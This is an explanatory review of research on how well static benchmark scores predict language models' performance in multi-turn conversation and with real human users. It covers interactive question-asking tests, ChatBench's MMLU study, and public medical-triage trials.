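Fan and colleagues also gave four models the answers to every permitted question at the start, so the models didn't need to ask. In a separate test, the program gave a wrong answer to the model's second question and corrected the answer on the next turn.

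| Model | Has to ask | All evidence at the start | An earlier answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 43.7% | 46.3% | 36.0% |

Most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to come from how well they use evidence rather than how well they ask for it, since the gap only narrowed from 25 to 16 points when both models had all the evidence. The corrections lowered scores more than the need to ask questions did. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 17 points, which fits its tendency to report old prices in *Hy-MultiTurn*.

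A formatting mistake also ends the game if the program can't read the message. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 316 such mistakes. If that count covers all 2,370 games, these mistakes account for about half of its failures, and its reasoning is better than its score suggests.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) separated asking from using the answers in another way. In one of its tasks, a model asks a simulated user ten questions about films and then recommends a film. When Gemini 2.0 Flash asked the questions and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro made the recommendation, the score was 75.7%. With the roles swapped, it was 75.2%. The reported changes in score imply that Flash scored roughly 67% working alone and Pro roughly 84%, so Pro was better at both parts by about the same amount. In the same benchmark, the largest of three Gemini 2.0 models beat the two cheaper ones on all five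 tasks.

Models can't solve some problems without asking questions. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 short, puzzling stories, each with a hidden explanation. No model found any of the explanations from the story alone. When the models had 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4% of the stories, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3 Max 4.3%.

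### A teammate who goes quiet

People sometimes hold back information even when someone asks for it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In some tasks, a colleague who knows a vital fact becomes upset and withdraws. Each model first attempts every task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves this way count towards its score. A low score should therefore reflect poor teamwork rather than failure to solve the underlying problem.

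In one task, the model is the chief mate of a cargo ship at night. The third mate has seen a new hurricane warning but hesitates to share the details, because the captain told him to stop panicking the last time he called. Claude Opus 5.5 offered to make the call with him and take responsibility for it, and the third mate shared his plot of the storm. Qwen 3.7 Max told him that the captain's orders overrode his reluctance. The third mate stayed quiet, and Qwen decided to hold course until 5 a.m., by which time the ship would have been in hurricane-force winds.

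Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 45% of the quiet-teammate tests on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 56%, and 12 of the 18 models passed 17% or fewer. Each model used the lightest reasoning setting its developer offers. At a higher setting, Gemini 4 Argon's pass rate rose from 53% to 71%. The quiet teammate follows a script and speaks only after a particular kind of reassurance, so a model could fail with a reply that would have worked on a real person.

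Across the 17 models with both scores, the overall teamwork score correlates at 0.92 with Humanity's Last Exam, a static test. A buyer comparing a weak model with a strong one could therefore have predicted most of the difference in teamwork from their exam scores. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe teamwork as a distinct ability that general capability doesn't guarantee.

Exam scores are much less useful for predicting teamwork scores among the top models. Among the six models that score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, the rank correlation with teamwork is −0.26, but the group is too small for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the exam (59.1% to 52.9%) but lower on teamwork (65.3 to 74.5).

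On one of the eight aspects of teamwork, more capable models tended to score slightly lower. This aspect tested how models responded when a pushy colleague demanded a worse deal for the team and threatened to walk away. Its correlation with a general capability index was −0.34, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the other seven. But the deals that models accepted after giving in were still worth 93% of the best possible total, so the team lost little.

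### Separate skills or one ability

The high correlations suggest that conversational tasks mostly test the same ability under harder conditions. If so, models that score equally well with complete information should differ in conversation only by chance. If conversation also requires a separate skill, a model whose score drops unusually little in one kind of conversation should also see unusually small drops in others.

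Laban and colleagues published scores that allow a rough test of whether coping with gradual information is a general skill. For each model, one can calculate the share of its score that it kept on each task when the instructions came in pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% on writing Python functions but only 35% on tool calls, while Llama 3.3 70B kept 72% and 75%. Between pairs of the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the rank correlations of these shares range from −0.59 to 0.14 and average about −0.1. These 15 models therefore show no sign of a general skill, and their losses seem to depend on how each model handles each kind of task.

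Training experiments are evidence against a single ability, though. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to handle instructions split across turns. It raised five models' scores on database queries from 25–40% to 51–82%, and all but the smallest model kept their single-turn performance. A developer can therefore greatly improve a model in conversation without making it better at problems stated in full, and a static score wouldn't reflect the improvement.

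A stronger test would give the same current models instructions split across turns, options presented one at a time, and games that require asking questions. Researchers would predict each result from static scores, then check whether the models that beat the prediction in one setting also beat it in the others. In the banking experiment, the gaps between actual and predicted results were consistent between two halves of the same set of tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A similar correlation across settings would be good evidence of a separate conversational skill, while one near zero would mean that buyers have to test models in each setting separately.

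## People answering MMLU questions with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) recruited people, whereas most of the conversational tests described so far simulate the user with a program or another language model. It compared a model alone, a person alone and a person with the model on the same 396 MMLU questions. GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

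Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

### Three ways of answering the same question

The questions came from five parts of MMLU: elementary mathematics (95 questions), high school mathematics (95), college mathematics (38), conceptual physics (84) and moral scenarios (84). The moral scenarios questions ask whether people in short stories did something clearly wrong. Chang and colleagues dropped questions that an earlier review of MMLU had found faulty. They also ran OpenAI's o1 on the questions and checked the ones it got wrong by hand.

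For the main study, the researchers registered their analyses in advance and recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person received $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents per correct answer. They answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, randomly chosen to be either GPT-4o or Llama. Some could use the chatbot straight away, while others first had to answer each question on their own. All participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the question. The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies, but the results below come only from the main study.

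Chang and colleagues measured how accurately the models answered on their own, using two formats. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with a single letter, much as in MMLU's original procedure. In the free-text format, it received only the question and the options and replied as it would in a chat. GPT-4o then extracted the chosen option from the reply. Each model answered nearly every question 50 times in each format.

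One question shown to participants concerns a bag of 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone draws two marbles without putting the first one back, and participants must find the probability that both are the same colour. The options are 1/8, 8/15, 1/15 and 7/15. The following answers are invented to show what can happen in each condition.

A person working alone has to remember that drawing two reds and drawing two blues both count, and that only nine marbles are left for the second draw. Someone who forgets the blues gets 2/15, which isn't one of the answer choices, and may have to guess.

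A model answering in free text can work through the problem:

(4 × 3 + 6 × 5) / (10 × 9) = 42/90 = 7/15

In the letter-only format, it has to choose D without writing any of this down.

A person using the model might type, "I take a marble from a bag with 4 red and 6 blue, then take another. What's the chance they match?" The message doesn't say the first marble stays out. If the model assumes the marble goes back, its answer is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. The closest option is 8/15, about 0.53, so the person picks it and gets the question wrong, even though the model's arithmetic was correct for the question it received. A more careful person might notice that 0.52 isn't among the options, reread the question and supply the missing detail.

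### Accuracy with and without a user

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages give each subject equal weight. They are calculated from rounded scores, so some gaps differ by a point from the published ones.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model, straight away | Person with model, after own attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
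| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| | Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| | Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| | Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| | Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
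| | Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |
| Average | GPT-4o | 55 | 69 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| | Llama | 58 | 38 | 61 | 67 | 70 |

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points on average, mostly because the scores were too low. Free-text scores differed by 10 points. Much of the letter-only error comes from not letting the model write out its working. It can do so in an ordinary chat and on newer tests such as MMLU-Pro, so the 10-point figure is the fairer guide for those tests.

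GPT-4o's free-text scores were higher than the accuracy of users working with the model in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama's were close to user-with-model accuracy in mathematics, somewhat lower in physics, and more than 20 points lower in moral scenarios. A buyer therefore couldn't correct for the presence of a user by subtracting a fixed amount from the free-text scores.

The chatbots still helped. People who tried each question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after consulting the model and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People using GPT-4o scored about 20 points higher on average than people working alone. The exception was moral scenarios with Llama, where people scored 79% alone and 72 to 74% with the model, although that drop could be due to chance.

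### Why the gap shrank

The gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed because GPT-4o's average fell from 85% alone to 75% with users, while Llama's rose from 61% to 67% or 70%. Most of Llama's rise came from moral scenarios, where people were much better than the model. In the other four subjects, the gap still shrank from about 25 points to 9 or 6, mainly because GPT-4o's users scored about 14 points below GPT-4o alone.

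Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations to see where the losses came from. They counted a conversation as resembling the benchmark if the person's first real message closely restated the question, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations met all three conditions.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which a person got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly all 50 times on its own. There were over 300 of these conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

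| What the model had told the person | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In about a third of GPT-4o's failures, the person had the right answer available but chose another. In the rest, GPT-4o never gave the right answer, although it could reliably do so when given the full question. In 69% of these conversations, the person's first message wasn't a close restatement of the question. People often asked something related but different, and left out information the model needed, as in the marble example.

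Leaving information out of a question lowers a strong model's accuracy more than a weak one's. If a person omits a vital fact, both models are likely to fail, and GPT-4o's better mathematics may not help. Llama's accuracy has less room to fall because it gets many of the questions wrong even when they are complete.

Users also correctly answered some questions that the models nearly always got wrong on their own. In 49% of these successes with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person's wording may have helped. In about 10% of the successes, the model improved as the conversation went on. People also chose the right option after the model's last answer was wrong, more often with Llama, which made more mistakes. Some of these corrections must be lucky guesses, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

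Chance differences between the groups may also explain part of the narrowing. The people assigned to Llama were slightly better on their own, averaging 58% compared with 55% for those assigned to GPT-4o. Measured by improvement over people working alone, GPT-4o's lead is about 12 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 9 for those who tried the question themselves first, which is still far less than 25 points.

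### The order of the models

Users of GPT-4o, the stronger model, still did better than Llama's users in nine of the ten comparisons across the five subjects and two procedures, and tied in the other. The benchmark scores therefore predicted which model would help people more, but the gap between the scores was much larger than the gap between the users' results.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, whose benchmark scores were far apart. Treating the published standard errors as independent gives rough 95% intervals for GPT-4o's lead of 3 to 14 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 0 to 11 points among those who first tried answering on their own. A single pair can't establish how much the gaps between newer models would shrink. If they shrank in the same proportion, a three-point lead would become about one point or less, which few buyers would notice.

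Chang and colleagues point out that the smaller gap could change which model is worth deploying. A light model that runs on a person's own device might be good enough if it does only slightly worse with users than a much larger remote model. A company that wants software to answer exam-style questions with no person involved would still have reason to pay for the 25-point advantage.

### Predicting success on single questions

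Model-alone accuracy was a weaker predictor of which questions people would get right. Across questions, the model's free-text accuracy correlated with user-with-model accuracy at 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who first tried to answer on their own.

Only a handful of people answered each question with each model, so chance lowers these correlations. To estimate by how much, Chang and colleagues simulated people who had exactly the same chance of success on each question as the model alone, drawing as many random answers per question as they had real ones. The simulated correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, far above the real ones. People with the model therefore don't succeed and fail on the same questions as the model alone.

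The simulation doesn't show how high the correlation would be without noise, though. When GPT-4o alone always gets a question right, every simulated person does too, but if real people get that question right 80% of the time, a sample of five can easily score 60% or 100%. If, for example, a third of the variation in people's scores came from this kind of chance, the correlation without it would be 0.45/√(2/3), or about 0.55, which would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

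The scores were worse at predicting which questions a chatbot helps with most. Free-text accuracy correlated at only 0.26 or 0.27 with the improvement over people working alone. Combining it with people's own accuracy raised the correlation with the accuracy of people using the chatbot to 0.55 for those who tried the question themselves first and 0.63 for those who went straight to the chatbot. A company deciding which customer requests to pass to staff would therefore learn something from testing the model alone, but would also need to watch people use it.

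### Assigned questions and small stakes

The participants were answering somebody else's questions. People with their own questions may explain them more carefully than paid workers answering a dozen exam questions in a row, or less carefully, because no one has written the questions out for them. Chang and colleagues disabled copying because people usually don't have their own questions written down. This restriction is realistic for someone asking about a problem at home, but less so for a student with a worksheet or an employee with an email. People who can paste the whole question should do about as well as the free-text score suggests, provided they accept the model's answer.

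The four options also gave participants a way to check answers that most users don't have. Someone with a real marble problem couldn't use a list of options to rule out 0.52. In this respect, the study may overstate how often people catch a model's mistakes.

Accuracy was only about 3 points higher in the pilot that paid a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer than in the one that paid no bonus. But neither pilot tested how carefully people would check an answer that affected their health or income.

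The first pilot, with 100 people, also included GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two models and dropped GPT-4o-mini from the main study. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result is weak evidence that the two were equally useful.

### Similar experiments with other models

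In an earlier experiment, some models that were less accurate alone did better with users. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had 342 crowd workers answer MMLU questions with one of four models from the GPT-3 period. Each person answered half of a ten-question quiz with the model and half without it. On nutrition questions, OpenAI's small TextBabbage model was the least accurate alone but tied for best with users. On US foreign policy, OpenAI's Davinci was the best alone and AI21 Labs' Jumbo was the worst, but Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's.

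The pool had only 30 questions, six per subject, so one or two unusual questions could have produced either reversal. The overall results are more reliable. People using TextDavinci answered 69% correctly, compared with 54% for Jumbo, 52% for TextBabbage and 48% for Davinci. TextDavinci is a version of Davinci that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so its 21-point lead over Davinci suggests that post-training helped users a great deal.

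Lee and colleagues also saw people adapt to the model they had. Some TextBabbage users began including the answer options after getting vague replies. A Davinci user found that typing the start of a sentence for the model to finish worked better than asking a question. Such adjustments could narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, though they take more effort. Davinci's users needed about 2.7 queries per question, compared with about 1.8 for TextDavinci's.

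*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses data from 667 people and adjusts for question difficulty and each person's ability. It estimates that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 23. The six-point difference is close to the gap in ChatBench, though both results concern the same two models.

They also found that skill at working with a chatbot is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at taking another person's perspective did better with the chatbot, but not when working alone. According to Northeastern University, some participants asked the chatbot to help them answer "this question" without telling it what the question was. Improving a model's mathematics would not make up for the missing question, although a reply requesting it might.

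The gap between models also narrowed in a task more like office work. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could search the manual themselves or ask a chatbot that retrieved passages from it. The chatbot used a Llama 3 model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, assigned at random.

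People using the 3-billion-parameter model did significantly worse than the other two groups, but those using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models didn't differ significantly from each other. The largest model could still have a small advantage, since each group had fewer than 40 people. At all three sizes, people with the chatbot were more accurate than the chatbot was alone when given each question once. That comparison favours the people, because they could also read the manual and ask the chatbot again. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot helped.

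Participants could paste text in this task, and they most often began by pasting the question. When this failed, they split the question into parts or gave the chatbot more context, sometimes with passages they had found themselves. They did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, and many people didn't notice that turning around takes only a half circle.

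This experiment is recent, but its models are from the same generation as those in ChatBench. Current models would get nearly all of ChatBench's questions right when given them in full. The remaining errors with users would then depend mostly on whether people supply the necessary facts, whether the model detects that facts are missing, and whether people accept the right answer. Repeating the experiment with current models would show how much they have improved at detecting missing facts.

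### A simulated user trained on the conversations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues used their data to build a simulated user. They gave GPT-4o an MMLU question and told it to act as a person trying to answer the question with an AI system. It wrote a first message and, after each reply, either chose an option or wrote another message. They fine-tuned (further trained) it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions, training it to reproduce people's messages and answers, including their mistakes.

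They tested the simulated user on the other 159 questions, running ten new conversations per question with each model. The table compares its predictions of how accurately people answer when using each model to those of other methods, on questions that at least five people had answered with that model. IQA-EVAL is an earlier simulated user that relies on instructions alone.

| Prediction based on | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Mean error, GPT-4o (points) | Mean error, Llama (points) |
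|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only score | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Free-text score | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 | 22 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Fine-tuning the simulated user raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. Before fine-tuning, it rarely made the mistakes people make and succeeded far too often. For Llama, however, the free-text score, which needs no simulated user, predicted better than either simulated user without fine-tuning and nearly as well as the fine-tuned one. The gain was clearer for GPT-4o.

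The simulated user was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and Llama, then tested on how well it predicted people's results on new questions with the same two models. Someone choosing a new model needs to know how people would do with a model that wasn't in its training data, which is harder to predict. Microsoft's *chatbench-distilgpt2*, a small, freely available version of the simulated user, also comes with a warning that it is unsuitable for conversations that don't resemble MMLU questions.

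Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran ChatBench with simulated users in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* The simulated users scored 83.2% with GPT-4o and 71.4% with Llama. Real people who went straight to the chatbot scored about 78% and 69%, weighted by the number of questions in the same way. The simulation ranked the two models correctly and found a similar gap between them, but somewhat overestimated people's scores.

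Gong and colleagues tested whether models that are better at inferring other people's thoughts also work better with users. They used prompts and extra training to raise models' scores on static tests of this ability, in which a model reads a story and answers multiple-choice questions about it. None of the seven modified models did significantly better on ChatBench with simulated users, and overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. This study compared modified models with their originals, whereas most studies of prediction compare different models, which vary in many ways at once.

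The choice of simulated user can change a success rate considerably. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the simulated user was a model trained to write like real users instead of an ordinary assistant. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had more encouraging results, using 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated users given profiles of real users reached a rank correlation of over 0.7 with human ratings, at 3% of the cost.

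Customer service tests have the same problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that existing simulated users don't reproduce the success rates or the kinds of failure seen when real people use the same agent. Its method, which derives the simulated user's instructions from records of real sessions, came closer on τ²-Bench, whose format the banking test uses. The success rates of the 15 bank agents could therefore differ with real customers, even if the better agents stayed ahead.

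## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Someone deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance has no list of options to check a chatbot's reply against, whereas ChatBench's participants had four. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on decisions of this kind. Three language models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description of the patient. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who looked things up in their usual way.

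### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of patients at home and revised them until they agreed on what each patient should do. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one description, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). It also mentions the student's degree course and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

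Participants chose one of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named all the conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each description suggested. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one that these doctors had listed.

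The team randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from the company Cohere that searches the web before replying) or a control group. Controls could use any method they would normally use at home, and most turned to a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person handled up to two scenarios between August and October 2024, giving 600 answers per group.

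| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per person's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

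The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users named one in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, so the control group did so in at most about 48%.

The chatbots made no clear difference to how often people chose the right action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The published test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within about two points of the control group, so GPT-4o users and Llama 3 users differed by at most about four points. When the models chose alone, GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points. ChatBench also found a smaller gap among users than between the models alone, but the stronger model kept a visible lead.

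### Where the right answer got lost

Much of the loss occurred before the model made any suggestion. In conversation, GPT-4o named a relevant condition less often than when it had the whole description, by 29 percentage points. The drop was 32 points for Llama 3 and 18 for Command R+. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

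Two people given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency, but GPT-4o also failed to ask the first person about this decisive fact.

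Models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the case. Another gave a user part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

People also left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one in 66 to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one, so at best about half of the relevant suggestions reached the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

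Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. A model asked for every relevant condition can easily list more conditions than a person who types one or two. But the scoring can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were people answering the same question.

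### Command R+ in conversation

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, 7.5 points ahead of GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues didn't report a test of this difference. Their margins of error, about 6 points either way for each model, give a rough 95% interval for the lead of −1 to 16 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. The usual formula for 600 separate conversations would give 2 to 13 points, but it ignores that most people had two conversations.

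Even if Command R+ did mention relevant conditions more often, this didn't benefit its users, who named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. It may have mentioned them more often because it offered more possibilities or because it searched the web, and neither would help someone who couldn't tell which suggestion to believe. All three models also scored above 90% when tested alone, which left little room for those scores to predict any ranking of the models.

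### MedQA questions and simulated patients

A developer who relied on a medical exam could have missed these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 US licensing exam questions from MedQA about the ten scenarios' conditions. The models mostly scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than its users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their accuracy at choosing an action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

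MedQA scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results. This is partly due to noise, because some scenarios had few matching questions (6 for tinnitus and 10 for subarachnoid haemorrhage). With 10 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The comparison shows that good MedQA results on pneumonia questions don't mean that users will handle a pneumonia scenario well, but with only three models, it can't show whether a model with a much higher overall MedQA score would help people more. *Stop Listening to Me!*, which compared 17 models without human users, found a moderate relationship between MedQA accuracy and accuracy when the answer options arrived in sequence.

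The other candidate was a simulated patient. The team gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did alone, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

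Bean and colleagues then fitted a line to predict people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored, on average, 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher.

| Slope (with 95% margin) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
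| Naming a condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A simulation can rank scenarios correctly and still produce a low slope, so the slopes for choosing an action are weaker evidence against it than they seem. For example, if simulated accuracy rises from 0 to 100% between two scenarios while people's accuracy rises from 30 to 60%, the slope is only 0.3. The slopes for naming conditions are close to zero, so the simulation was not useful for predicting which conditions people would miss. However, each line is based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a modest relationship.

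This simulated patient relied on instructions alone. Training it on real conversations, as Chang and colleagues did with theirs, might have improved its predictions.

### Objections to the trial

Many people in the control group used the NHS website, which probably suited the task well because the five actions correspond to NHS services. The trial shows that these chatbots were no improvement on what people already do, but it had no group without any help, so it doesn't show that the chatbots were useless.

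The participants were also acting as patients, and it's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. Real patients can answer follow-up questions that the written description doesn't cover, and they have more reason to be careful than a volunteer earning £2.25. But they may be frightened, and they don't have a doctor's written summary of their symptoms to consult.

The most serious objection is that the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. Better medical knowledge can't add much when the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Users would gain more from models that asked better questions and made the important suggestion stand out.

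A small test in July 2026 suggests that newer models still don't reliably ask questions before giving medical advice. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague message and gave them to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In one case, the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but wrote only about vomiting and possible food poisoning. None of the models asked about long-term illness or medication.

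A short instruction to gather the key facts first reduced the number of early replies containing advice from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The models did eventually correct most of the patients' dangerous plans, such as going to sleep, once the patients mentioned them.

### Trials with real patients

People can also learn to use a chatbot better. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 2,113 people in China. Everyone consulted the same health chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini, but half first received short video lessons on topics such as how to start a conversation. Assessors used the transcripts to score each person's awareness of their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, apparently on a five-point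 scale.

A benchmark score couldn't have predicted that difference, because both groups used the same model. But the trial had no group without the chatbot, and the transcripts don't show whether people then made the right medical decisions.

Other trials with patients have tested safer or narrower tasks than deciding whether someone needs an ambulance. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Google's diagnostic system AMIE interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and a doctor watched each conversation and could stop it. The paper also cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

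A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes a closer successor to Bean and colleagues' trial. The newer trial randomly assigns members of the public to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compares their diagnoses and care decisions with those of doctors and of DeepSeek alone. The results would help show whether a more recent model narrows the gap in accuracy between the model alone and people using it.

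### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its advice on how urgently patients need care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they gave it 60 scenarios under 16 conditions each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender or whether a relative played down the symptoms. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

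*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that result came from the test itself. The prompts required the model to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The model was also told to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions.

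The 51.6% failure rate comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, each tested in 16 versions. Two describe asthma attacks and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 scenarios, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. A doctor checked the versions rewritten in a patient's voice, and two language models converted the free-text answers to letters.

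| Message and answer | All 60 scenarios, acceptable urgency | Four emergencies, too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The answer format made a large difference in the emergencies, and free-text answers looked worse. Every failure among the free-text replies to patients' wording was graded C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the graders recorded C.

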